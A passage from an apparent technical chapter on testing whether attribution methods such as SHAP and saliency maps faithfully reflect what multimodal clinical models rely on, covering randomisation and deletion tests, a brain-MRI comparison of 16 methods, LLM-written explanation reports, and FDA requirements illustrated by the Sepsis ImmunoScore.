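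Even when a model adds separate scores for the image and the record, those scores need a reference value. An image score of +0.8 and a record score of −0.3 give the same total as +0.3 and +0.2, so a developer who moves a constant from one score to the other changes the apparent contributions without changing any prediction. Applying a threshold to the total can also reintroduce an interaction between the inputs. If the image and the record each add 1 and an alarm sounds at 1.5, their contributions to the total are separate, but the alarm sounds only when both are present.

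## Testing the attribution method itself

An attribution method can wrongly identify which inputs a model relies on even when its mathematics suits the auditor's question, so the method needs testing too. This is hard because there is usually no known answer to compare its output with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore build models that rely on known inputs, or they damage a model or its data in a way that should change the attribution and check whether it does.

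### Models with a known answer

An attribution method can be tested on a model where the correct answer is known, and the easiest case to set up is an input that contributes nothing. In a fusion model, an auditor can disconnect the scan by replacing the image encoder's output with the same fixed numbers for every patient. The model can then no longer respond to the scan, so a method that still gives the scan a share of, say, 15% has failed.

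Two kinds of Shapley calculation can fail this test. Conditional values can assign credit to a disconnected scan if it is correlated with the rest of the record, as they did with the unused urea result in the kidney example. A regression on too few sampled subsets can also give the scan's patches small positive and negative values, which add up when the auditor sums their absolute values. In that case, the scan's share in the disconnected model roughly indicates how much of its share in the intact model could be noise.

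An attribution method can pass and still divide the credit wrongly among the inputs the model does use. To check for this error, the auditor can plant a shortcut.

1. Add a mark, such as a small bright square in one corner, to most training images that show the disease and to few of the others.
2. Train a model on these images.
3. Add the mark to test images and remove it again. If the output doesn't follow the mark, the model hasn't learned the shortcut and the test can't continue.
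4. Run the attribution method on marked images. It fails if it doesn't highlight the mark.

The third step matters because planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. A method that passes the test may still miss a faint, diffuse opacity, which is harder to highlight than a bright square.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a similar test with two objects in each image, one of which determines the label. One model learned to name a digit and another to name a shape. For the same image, the saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels that an attribution method credits) correctly highlighted the digit for the first model and the shape for the second. The datasets that Wenderoth and colleagues built from the exclusive-or rule serve the same purpose for interactions.

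### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't require a known answer. In the first, the auditor makes a saliency map for the trained network, then replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. The auditor makes a new map after each layer. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on what it learned.

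In the second test, the auditor trains another copy of the network on images with randomly shuffled diagnoses until it has memorised at least 95% of them, then compares its maps with the original network's on the same test images. If the maps match, the method reveals nothing about the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests mainly on photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes. Two methods passed: plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even after every weight was randomized. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any model.

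Integrated gradients and a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient both produced maps in which a viewer could still make out a bird after the researchers had randomized many of the network's layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored plus and minus signs, but dropped to about zero when they kept them. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the maps.

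The same randomisation check is worth running on modality shares that ignore the sign of each contribution, such as MM-SHAP's. A randomised network still responds to its inputs, so the image's share needn't fall to zero. But if the image's share is about 45% in both the trained model and several randomised copies, that figure probably reflects the network's design or the number of image patches, and is no evidence of what the model learned.

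Passing the randomisation tests is weak evidence, since a method that drew a different meaningless pattern for every network would also pass. Whether a method fails depends partly on the images. In the two-object test, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* concludes that such tests give no reason to prefer one to the other. An auditor should therefore run the test on the kind of images the clinical model receives.

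### Deleting what the method marks as important

If an attribution method has found the pixels that matter, deleting them should lower accuracy more than deleting others. But as with ablation, deleting pixels also gives the network unfamiliar input, which can itself lower accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with an average value, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered photographs.

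Their solution is *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain".

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% with an average value, and repeat with larger fractions up to 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each damaged dataset, five per setting, and average their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with random deletion and with deletion guided by an edge detector. The method fails if accuracy is no lower than after random deletion.

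Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all failed to clearly beat random deletion. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, did so.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

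ROAR has a more basic limitation for auditing an installed model, because it measures the accuracy of new networks. Suppose again that a model uses creatinine and ignores urea. A faithful method ranks creatinine first, but once creatinine is deleted, a new network can learn to use urea and be just as accurate, so the faithful method would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed, and they recommend watching for a sudden drop as the deleted fraction grows. Even so, ROAR is better evidence about which inputs in a dataset are informative than about which ones a particular model relies on.

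The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the label. If a method marks a small round spot on films with a nodule and a broad area on films with an enlarged heart, a retrained network can tell the two conditions apart by shape alone. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good method look bad. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrated this leak by training a network to classify photographs from the outlines of the deleted areas alone. A reviewer can run the same check, and if the network performs above chance, the deletion scores are suspect. The paper's correction, part of a benchmark called ROAD, fills each deleted pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the deleted area harder to recognise.

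The correction doesn't remove every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026) reports that both ROAR and ROAD give blurry maps better scores. Blurring a map without consulting the model can't add information about the model, so the improvement in score must reflect something else. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, so deleting a solid patch removes more information than deleting the same number of scattered pixels.

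### Sixteen methods compared on brain MRI

Few medical studies have compared tests of this kind on the same model. Jin, Li and Hamarneh did so for 16 heat-map methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022). They trained a network to separate high-grade from lower-grade brain tumours using four MRI contrasts (T1, T1 with dye, T2 and FLAIR), treating each as a modality. The network was 87.8% accurate in five-fold cross-validation.

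They first calculated the Shapley value φ(*m*) of each contrast *m* with the formula given earlier, and called it the ground truth. The value function was the fixed network's test accuracy with all missing contrasts set to zero. With four contrasts, the formula gives a weight of 1/4 to the change in accuracy from adding *m* when no other contrast is present, and the same weight to the change from adding it to all three others. The changes from adding *m* to each of the six sets of one or two other contrasts get a weight of 1/12 each.

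For each method, they then added up the positive heatmap values for each contrast and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They couldn't score three methods this way because those methods produced one map for all four contrasts. The other 13 scored between 0.27 and 0.87.

The table lists eight of the methods. The deletion score compares deletion in the map's order with random deletion on the same network, without retraining. A higher score is better. The last two columns come from experiments described below.

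| Method | Agreement with Shapley ranking | Deletion score | Synthetic tumours | Clinicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
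| Feature ablation | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

A different method ranks first on each of the four tests, even when all 16 methods are compared. A developer who reports only one test could therefore make a weak method look like the best available.

Jin and colleagues conclude that most methods correctly identified the important contrasts, but the evidence is limited. Four contrasts form only six pairs, so a single pair in the wrong order lowers tau to 0.67. The published averages and standard deviations also appear to come from only five comparisons, one per fold. For example, three perfect rankings and two with one wrong pair each give 0.87 ± 0.16, the figures published for the best method.

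#### Can a Shapley value be the ground truth?

The Shapley ranking comes from one removal experiment, in which black images replaced the missing contrasts, and a different substitute might change the order. The ranking is also based on accuracy over the whole test set, so if the network relied on FLAIR for one unusual patient, a faithful heat map for that patient would disagree with the ranking used as "ground truth".

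Two rows of the table support this doubt. Shapley value sampling also estimates Shapley values, but for the model's output on each patient, and it agreed with the accuracy-based ranking at only 0.47. Jin and colleagues also discarded negative heat, which may explain part of the gap. Guided backpropagation scored 0.80, although its maps barely depended on the network in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. It may have ranked the contrasts well simply because the informative ones also have the sharpest edges. A modality Shapley value can serve as a reference for how much each contrast contributes to the model's accuracy under that substitute, but not for reliance in general.

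Jin and colleagues' second experiment had a better reference. They generated artificial tumours that were round for one grade and irregular for the other. The shape on the dye-enhanced T1 image always matched the label, while the shape on FLAIR matched it 70% of the time. They trained a network and then ran a counterfactual test, which needs no Shapley values, on images where the two contrasts showed opposite shapes. The network was right on 99% of the images where T1 showed the correct shape and 0% of those where FLAIR did, so it evidently relied on T1 alone.

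They scored the maps with their own metric, *modality-specific feature importance*:

MSFI = Σ φ(*m*) × (heat inside the tumour on *m* / all heat on *m*) ÷ Σ φ(*m*)

In this experiment φ is 1 for T1 with dye and 0 for the other contrasts. No method scored above 0.49, so on average more than half of the heat on the T1 image lay outside the tumour that determined the answer.

However, the metric ignores how heat is distributed among contrasts, because it divides the heat on each contrast by that contrast's own total. A map with 1 unit of heat on the T1 tumour and 99 units on FLAIR would get a perfect score, although almost all its heat is on the wrong contrast. The test may also have favoured edge-like maps, because the tumour's outline was the evidence, which could explain why guided backpropagation came first.

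#### Ratings and outlines measure plausibility

Six neurosurgeons, five still in training, rated how closely each map matched their clinical judgement. They saw scans from only two patients, and the network had graded one correctly and the other incorrectly. The raters' agreement was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). SmoothGrad got the highest rating, 0.7, but scored 0.03 on the synthetic tumours.

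One neurosurgeon gave a map 75 out of 100 because it located the tumour well on FLAIR but didn't give priority to T1 with dye. If the network did rely on FLAIR for that patient, the neurosurgeon marked the map down for correctly showing which input the network used. Jin and colleagues also noticed that doctors tended to assume the maps were faithful, and so accepted or rejected the network's advice based on how sensible the map looked.

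Overlap with an expert's outline has the same limitation. The usual score, *intersection over union*, is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. The heat map of scanner markings in the earlier example would score zero even if it was faithful. An edge detector could score well just by tracing the broken bone. Overlap is evidence of faithfulness only if another test has shown that the model uses the outlined region. A low score is still worth investigating, because it means that either the map doesn't highlight the finding or the model doesn't use it.

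Plausible maps could still be useful if they looked worse whenever the model was wrong. Jin and colleagues checked this by scoring maps of real tumours with MSFI. For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores for correct and incorrect predictions differed significantly, but they overlapped so much that a doctor couldn't have used a map to spot an error.

### A deletion check on metastasis predictions

*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* tests its own SHAP values. The models use six months of hospital records to predict whether a patient's cancer will have spread one month later, in four groups of patients with breast, colon, lung or prostate cancer. The researchers masked each patient's features from most to least important according to SHAP, then in the opposite order, and then at random. If the SHAP ranking is faithful, masking the most important features first should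 change the output soonest.

It did so for colon, lung and prostate cancer. For breast cancer, the curves for the two opposite orders were nearly the same. The paper still finds "at least moderate faithfulness" in all four groups, and suggests that the breast cancer model's predictive information is spread evenly over many features. That may be true, but a ranking that didn't reflect the features' importance would produce the same curves. The SHAP values could help to distinguish these explanations, because features that matter about equally should have similar values.

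The published curves show the average output over all patients, so increases in some patients can hide decreases in others. Plotting how far each patient's output moves from its original value would avoid this. Part of the change may also come from the unfamiliar input, because the masks are placeholders for missing data.

The researchers also deleted every sentence that mentioned metastasis or a tumour-staging code, to see whether the models simply repeated a doctor's suspicion. The AUC of the colon cancer model fell from 0.820 to 0.729. The results for breast and lung cancer didn't change, which the paper suggests may be because those test patients had few or no such sentences. The deletions could also test the attributions, because SHAP should have given the deleted sentences a lot of credit in the colon cancer patients whose predictions changed.

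### Credit for a test that the patient never had

Missing data provide another check, because a PET scan that was never done contains no evidence about the patient. Kamalov calls any credit given to a missing modality *phantom attribution*, and measures it as the missing modalities' share of the total absolute Shapley values. This share averaged 12 to 23%, as mentioned earlier, but rose to between 28 and 45% when MRI, amyloid PET, spinal-fluid tests and genotype were all missing.

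A perfect score on a known-answer test can come from the way the test is set up. When average values replaced the missing data, phantom attribution was exactly zero. This happened because the reference patient for the Shapley calculation also had average values everywhere, so replacing a missing test with its reference value changed nothing. When Kamalov instead used a sample of real participants as the reference, phantom attribution for the same model was 17.8%.

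Phantom attribution was highest, at 22.6%, when software estimated the missing values from the patient's other data, and lowest, at 11.7%, when the model received average values and a flag for each missing modality. In the first case, a patient with poor memory scores would probably get an abnormal estimated PET result, which then receives some of the attribution that belongs to the memory scores. Kamalov suggests that some of the phantom attribution could be legitimate, because the absence of a test can itself be informative. This probably explains little here, because the models were trained only on people with complete data and couldn't have learned who tends to miss a test.

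#### When a language model writes the explanation

Developers increasingly use language models to turn such attributions into short reports for doctors. Kamalov tested three freely available models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 51,200 reports about 40 people. The freely available models acknowledged missing tests 48% of the time when the prompt did not name them and 88% of the time when it did. Naming the missing tests also reduced the proportion of claims that cited one as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%.

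The reports often stated whether getting a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov could check these statements because he had hidden the test results himself. He restored them, ran the model again, and counted a change of at least 10 percentage points as real. When the writing process didn't include such a check, the free models' statements were right 27 to 41% of the time, and they usually overstated the value of the missing test. In free prose, Sonnet was right at most 17% of the time and mostly understated the test's value. A table of attributions doesn't contain this information, so the language models had to guess.

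When software compared each statement with the rerun and sent errors back for correction, accuracy rose to 69% for the free models and 99.9% for Sonnet. This shows that the correction process works, but it is only weak evidence about the language models' own judgement, because the software had told them what was wrong.

The software was much worse at detecting when a report got the direction of an effect wrong, for example by listing a reassuring result as a risk factor. It flagged no such errors in 50 reports. Claude Fable 5.1 found a wrong direction or a misstated fact about the patient in 27 of them, and a physician confirmed its annotations. The physician reviewed a finished draft instead of annotating the reports from scratch, which makes agreement more likely, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Automatic checks of explanations therefore also need to be validated.

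Errors in the attributions also carried over into the text. Kamalov estimates that the odds of citing a missing test double as phantom attribution rises from 0 to 100%, so a realistic increase of 10 percentage points raises the odds by only about 7%.

### How uncertain is a share?

A report that gives the scan "a share of 34%" should include an estimate of how much this figure would vary with other patients. The usual method is the *bootstrap*. The auditor draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the share. The auditor repeats this about a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

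The auditor must draw whole patients rather than individual images or reports, because those from the same person aren't independent. Kamalov's study did resample by person. Each language model wrote 3,200 reports per style of prompt, but these covered only 40 people, with 80 reports each. If reports on the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, a correct confidence interval would be about three times as wide as one that treated all 3,200 as independent.

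Comparisons between two models or methods should use the same patients and analyse the difference within each patient. Suppose the scan's share averages 40% in one model and 35% in another, with a standard deviation of 20 points among 100 patients. If the auditor treats the two sets of shares as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, and the five-point gap could be chance. But if the within-patient differences have a standard deviation of only 8 points, the standard error is 0.8 points and the gap is very unlikely to be chance.

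Kamalov used paired tests to compare the five ways of filling gaps over 15 runs, made by splitting the same people into five parts three times. The runs share most of their training data, and pairing doesn't correct for that overlap, so the very small p-values (down to 0.0006) overstate the evidence.

If the method samples subsets of inputs at random, the auditor should also repeat the calculation on the same patients with new random subsets. If an input's share changes noticeably between runs, the calculation needs more samples.

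*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* proposes an interval for a single patient.

1. Split the data in half, and use one half to train a separate model on every combination of modalities.
2. For each person in the other half, calculate how much each modality reduces the prediction error, as a Shapley value.
3. Fit curves that show how the low and high ends of these values vary with characteristics such as age and diagnosis.
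4. Read the new patient's interval off the curves.

The intervals contain the new patient's value about as often as intended, whatever the distribution of the data, although smoothing the curves weakens this guarantee. Because the method retrains the model for every combination of modalities, the intervals describe how useful a modality is likely to be, not how much an installed model relies on it.

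The paper applies the method to 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, predicting a score for memory and thinking from amyloid scans, tau scans and MRI. It also tests whether each type of scan matters in 12 subgroups. For amyloid, the p-value is 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ in carriers of the APOE3 gene variant but 1.00 in carriers of APOE2 and of APOE4. The paper treats the 1.00 results as not significant and offers biological reasons for them. But the test is one-sided, so a p-value that high means the estimated contribution is well below zero, and the amyloid scan made predictions worse. The test also treats values read off a single fitted curve as independent measurements and ignores the curve's uncertainty, which can push p-values towards 0 or 1.

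### A checklist for reviewers

1. Identify the exact model, output and substitute input behind the scores. Scores from retrained models don't describe the installed one.
2. Disconnect one input and confirm that its attribution is close to zero, using more than one reference.
3. Plant a shortcut, confirm by changing it that the model uses it, then see whether the method finds it.
4. Randomise the weights several times. The attributions should change.
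5. Delete inputs in the order of their attribution, in reverse and at random, with at least two substitutes. If the curves coincide, the ranking has failed.
6. Treat clinicians' ratings and overlap with outlines as evidence of plausibility only.
7. Ask for intervals from resampling whole patients, paired comparisons, and a repeat with new random subsets.
8. Check any written claim about what would change the prediction by running the model again.

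## What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical AI software that counts as a medical device. Its documents differ in legal force. A classification order sets binding conditions for every manufacturer of one type of device. Guidance, draft or final, only recommends ways to satisfy the law. The FDA uses discussion papers to gather opinions. A sepsis score that the agency authorised in 2024 shows how much evidence about a model's inputs the binding conditions can require.

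### A sepsis score that displays its reasons

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, estimates whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. It is for adults in hospital whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, it was the first AI tool for sepsis that the FDA authorised. The software uses up to 22 inputs: the patient's age, vital signs and blood test results. A random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, converts these inputs into a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories.

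The result screen also lists which inputs raised the score and which lowered it, based on their SHAP values. These values account for the difference between the patient's score and the average score of the training patients, according to the FDA decision summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical-software company.

That starting point affects how to read the screen. In the summary's example, a patient with a score of 92 has a white blood cell count of 11.5, slightly above the usual adult range, yet the screen lists the count among the inputs that lowered the risk. All the training patients had a blood culture ordered, so their average count was probably higher than that of healthy people, and 11.5 may be reassuring by comparison.

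The same patient had no result for albumin, one of ten optional inputs that the software estimates from the patient's other data when they are missing. The screen lists albumin as unavailable and gives it no value, which stops a doctor from crediting a test that nobody ran. But the estimated albumin still enters the model and can change the score, so the contributions on the screen may not add up to the difference from the average. In Kamalov's dementia study, this way of filling gaps gave missing tests the most credit.

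### The repeatability criterion

Prenosis tested whether small measurement errors would change the explanation. It made 200 copies of each validation patient's data and added random errors to the inputs, within limits taken from laboratory regulations or published research. The limits were 10% for creatinine, 25% for platelets and 1°C for temperature, for example. It then compared each input's SHAP values across the copies using the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how much of the variation in a set of values comes from real differences between patients. In its basic form,

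ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between copies of the same patient)

Suppose the contribution of respiratory rate has a standard deviation of 6 points between patients and 2 points between copies of the same patient. The variances are 36 and 4, so the ICC is 36/(36 + 4), or 0.90. If the standard deviation between patients were only 3 points, the ICC would be 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69, with the same measurement error.

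The criterion depended on an input's rank, which Prenosis determined by summing the input's absolute SHAP values over all validation patients. Procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, ranked first, followed by respiratory rate and platelets. The lower end of the ICC's 95% confidence interval had to exceed 0.90 for the top ten inputs and 0.75 for the other twelve, and no input could fall below 0.50.

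All the inputs met their targets except temperature, which fell short of 0.75 but stayed above 0.50. FDA's summary attributes this to the large errors added to temperature. That is plausible, because most patients' temperatures lie within a few degrees of each other, so an error of up to 1°C is large. The summary concludes that the SHAP values are "adequately reproducible and correct".

### Repeatable explanations can still be wrong

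The test supports the claim that the SHAP values are reproducible, but not that they are correct. Suppose Prenosis had replaced them with bars proportional to how far each of the patient's measurements was from the average. The ICC for creatinine would then equal that of the creatinine measurements. Errors of up to 10% are small compared with the difference in creatinine between patients with healthy and failing kidneys, so the ICC could easily exceed 0.90, even though the bars would have nothing to do with how the model computed the score.

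A faithful explanation can also fail the test. Decision trees split patients at thresholds, so a small input error can move a patient across one and change the score, and an accurate explanation would have to change too. A low ICC may therefore result from an unstable model, a poor explanation or, as with temperature, large input errors in the test.

The SHAP values may also look more stable than they are because the software, which averages 100 rounds of random sampling, always starts from the same random seed. If it reuses the same draws for every copy of a patient, the sampling error is much the same in each copy and hardly lowers the ICC. A different seed might have given the same patient different bars.

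Sampling error matters most for the small contributions. If the results of single rounds had a standard deviation of 10 points, an average of 100 rounds would have a standard error of 1 point. According to the published totals, procalcitonin moved the score by a little under 4 points in the average patient, and the white blood cell count moved it by less than 0.4. A standard error of 1 point would leave the procalcitonin figure fairly reliable but make the white blood cell figure meaningless. Prenosis could measure the actual sampling error by repeating the calculation with new random seeds.

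The white cell count ranked last of the 22 inputs, but white cells may matter more to the model than that rank suggests. Two other inputs, neutrophils and lymphocytes, are types of white cell, so the three may share credit for overlapping information. FDA's description of the method also doesn't specify whether the values that replace an input come from random training patients or from similar ones. That choice can decide whether an input the model doesn't use gets credit, as the creatinine and urea example showed.

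FDA's account of the SHAP analysis includes a user study but none of the faithfulness tests described earlier, such as randomising the model or disconnecting an input. In the study, thirty physicians, physician assistants and nurses answered questions about an image of the result screen, including whether they understood the SHAP values and found them useful in assessing sepsis risk. All of them scored above the 90% pass mark.

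That last question is hard to reconcile with the summary's warning that the SHAP values only explain the calculation. According to the warning, they are not meant to show an input's clinical importance or how much weight a clinician should give it. A clinician who finds them useful in judging a patient's risk may be using them in the way the warning rules out. The study is evidence that people can read the screen, but it does not establish that the explanation is faithful.

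### The binding conditions for sepsis software

Prenosis applied through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device that don't need the strictest controls. In granting the request, FDA (2024) created a new category under regulation 21 CFR 880.6316 and placed it in class II, for devices of moderate risk. Every device in the category must meet seven *special controls*, which are binding:

1. Clinical testing on representative patients who were not in the training data, with a justified reference diagnosis, justified performance goals, and results for each site and relevant subgroup.
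2. Non-clinical testing of four things: the precision and sensitivity range of the inputs, the reproducibility of the outputs when the inputs are perturbed, the effect of missing inputs, and whether a higher risk score always means a higher risk.
3. Software verification, validation and hazard analysis.
4. A study showing that the intended users can operate the device safely and interpret its results.
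5. A display that gives users the information they need to interpret the output.
6. Labelling that describes the data, the validation results, the inputs and outputs, and the situations in which the device may perform less well. It must also warn against using the output as the sole basis for a decision or to monitor treatment.
7. A plan for monitoring performance after the device goes on sale and for informing users of the results.

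None of these mentions SHAP, attribution or evidence of how much the model relies on each input. (A draft European annex on the manufacture of medicines does name SHAP.) A developer could therefore sell a sepsis score in the United States without explaining individual predictions. If the developer displays SHAP values, the second control may apply to them, since FDA's summary lists them among the algorithm's outputs. That would explain why Prenosis tested their reproducibility, although the order doesn't state that the control covers them.

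The perturbation tests in the second control do not show that the model relies on an input. Prenosis shifted the inputs up and down by half of their allowable error and compared the new risk scores with the originals. For each input, the points lay close to a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, meaning that the score hardly changed. Hospitals want this stability because laboratory measurements can be slightly off. But an input that the model ignored completely would do even better on this test, because its points would lie exactly on that line.

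#### The missing-input test as an ablation

The required analysis of missing inputs comes much closer to a test of reliance. Prenosis took the 305 validation patients with all 22 inputs and replaced the ten optional inputs with values estimated from the remaining ones. The optional inputs were age, albumin, bilirubin, lactate, two white cell counts and four routine blood chemistry results. This is an ablation of a fixed model. The table shows how many patients in each risk category had sepsis, as judged by the majority of three physicians.

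| Risk category | All inputs measured | Ten inputs estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 78 (2.6%) | 8 of 111 (7.2%) |
| Medium | 12 of 73 (16.4%) | 26 of 75 (34.7%) |
| High | 66 of 137 (48.2%) | 50 of 109 (45.9%) |
| Very high | 10 of 17 (58.8%) | 6 of 10 (60.0%) |

The estimates moved 83 of the 305 patients to a different category, 76 of them to a lower one. The number of patients with sepsis in the low and medium categories rose from 14 to 34. So the ten inputs affect the score as a group, and the twelve required ones can't fully make up for them. The SHAP values are at least roughly consistent with this, because the ten inputs together received about 31% of the total absolute attribution.

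By the published figures, the device did not meet all its main criteria in this extreme scenario, although FDA concluded in its summary that it did. One criterion was that the 95% confidence intervals for the medium and very high categories should not overlap. With all inputs measured, the intervals were 8.8 to 27.0% and 32.9 to 81.6%. With ten estimated, they overlapped, at 24.0 to 46.5% and 26.2 to 87.8%. The very high category held only ten patients in that scenario, so its interval was bound to be wide, and no validation patient had actually lacked more than seven inputs. Still, the result suggests that doctors should be wary of a low score when many inputs are missing.

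The same test could also check the explanations with little extra work. Prenosis could replace one optional input at a time and see whether the inputs with the largest SHAP values also change the score most. The two rankings needn't match exactly, but if replacing bilirubin, which ranked sixth, had no more effect than replacing neutrophils, which ranked twenty-first, the discrepancy would need an explanation. The special controls don't require this comparison.

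#### Other authorised devices

510k Database's *FDA Product Code SAK* lists two devices of this type, the ImmunoScore and one from Bayesian Health. Developers of later devices usually file a 510(k), a notification that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They must meet the same special controls, which require tests of perturbed and missing inputs but not of attributions. One detailed summary isn't enough to tell how often developers of other kinds of clinical AI give the FDA attribution evidence.

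The conditions also depend on the type of device. In June 2026, for example, the FDA put machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiological images into class II, if it comes with a plan agreed in advance for future changes (FDA, 2026). That category has its own special controls. To find out what evidence a particular product needed, readers can therefore start with its regulation number and read the order behind it.

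### Principles, draft guidance and the test for decision support

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued non-binding joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance and, when available, its logic. They don't prescribe an ablation or a swap, so a manufacturer could follow them with a clear description of the model and a chart of SHAP values without testing whether the chart is faithful to the model.

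The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions in January 2025. It recommends what developers should include when they apply to sell a device and how they should manage the device afterwards. The guidance would not be binding even in its final form. Its recommendations include describing the model's inputs and outputs. An auditor needs this description to design an ablation, but it doesn't show which of the inputs the model uses.

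The January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support concerns whether software is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The guidance gives FDA's non-binding interpretation of this statutory condition.

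A doctor can review a recommendation without knowing which inputs produced it. For example, she can check a suggested antibiotic dose against the patient's kidney function and a published formula. A SHAP chart might attribute 12 points of a risk score to creatinine, but she can't check whether 12 is the right number. The test therefore doesn't require evidence of which inputs the model relies on, and a chart of contributions doesn't automatically satisfy it.

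The Act's exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as models that interpret scans. The ImmunoScore uses no images, but FDA said in its 2022 guidance on decision support that software giving a risk score or probability should be regulated as a device, MedTech Dive reported. Hospitals were already using sepsis tools that the agency had never reviewed. Those tools may have no public summary like the one that makes it possible to examine the ImmunoScore.

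### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

The question of whether a model uses the image is most acute for vision-language models, and FDA has not yet settled how to evaluate them. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way. On August 18, 2026, the agency released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains no expectations, even proposed ones, about the evidence developers should submit. The paper therefore can't require or formally recommend a test of image use.

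The paper outlines an assessment the agency is considering, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes as modelled on the training and licensing of physicians. It has two parts, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* likens to board exams and supervised practice.

The first is benchmarking, in which the developer would run the finished device on reusable sets of test cases to assess its clinical knowledge, analytical ability, safety and performance in new settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists ten elements.

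The second is clinical confirmation, for which the paper offers five approaches:

- evaluating the device on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care without letting it influence decisions ("shadow deployment")
- testing it in standardised patient interactions
- having clinicians judge its output
- running a prospective study

In describing this assessment, neither Lenz nor Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions a test of whether a model uses the image it is given.

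A benchmark without such a test could be badly misleading. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model, which outscored radiologists on chest-radiograph questions, would have passed one. Adding the test takes little extra work, because a developer who has already built the benchmark can rerun it once without the images and once with other patients' images. Reporting balanced accuracy and the refusal rate would address most of the other problems in earlier audits.

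Clinical confirmation would catch some of these failures, but not reliably. If the clinical history usually agrees with the scan, a model that relies on the history would do well on past patients and might do well in a prospective study. It would fail on patients whose scan contradicts their history, but there may be too few of them to affect its average performance much. A swap test deliberately creates such cases. Shadow deployment is better at showing how a model responds when an image fails to arrive.

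#### What would count as passing

Even if FDA adopted tests of image use, someone would have to decide what result is good enough. Manufacturers normally derive pass marks from a device's design requirements, and Lenz criticises the paper for not discussing how to write such requirements for software whose output varies. It isn't obvious how far accuracy should fall without the image, because that depends on how many of the questions really need the image and how much the history legitimately contributes. One reasonable starting point would be to give clinicians the same altered cases, as Lotfinia and colleagues and Gurram did.

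The FDA suggests that the amount of evidence could depend on risk. Its proposed grid rates software by how far it directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. Covington also finds no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

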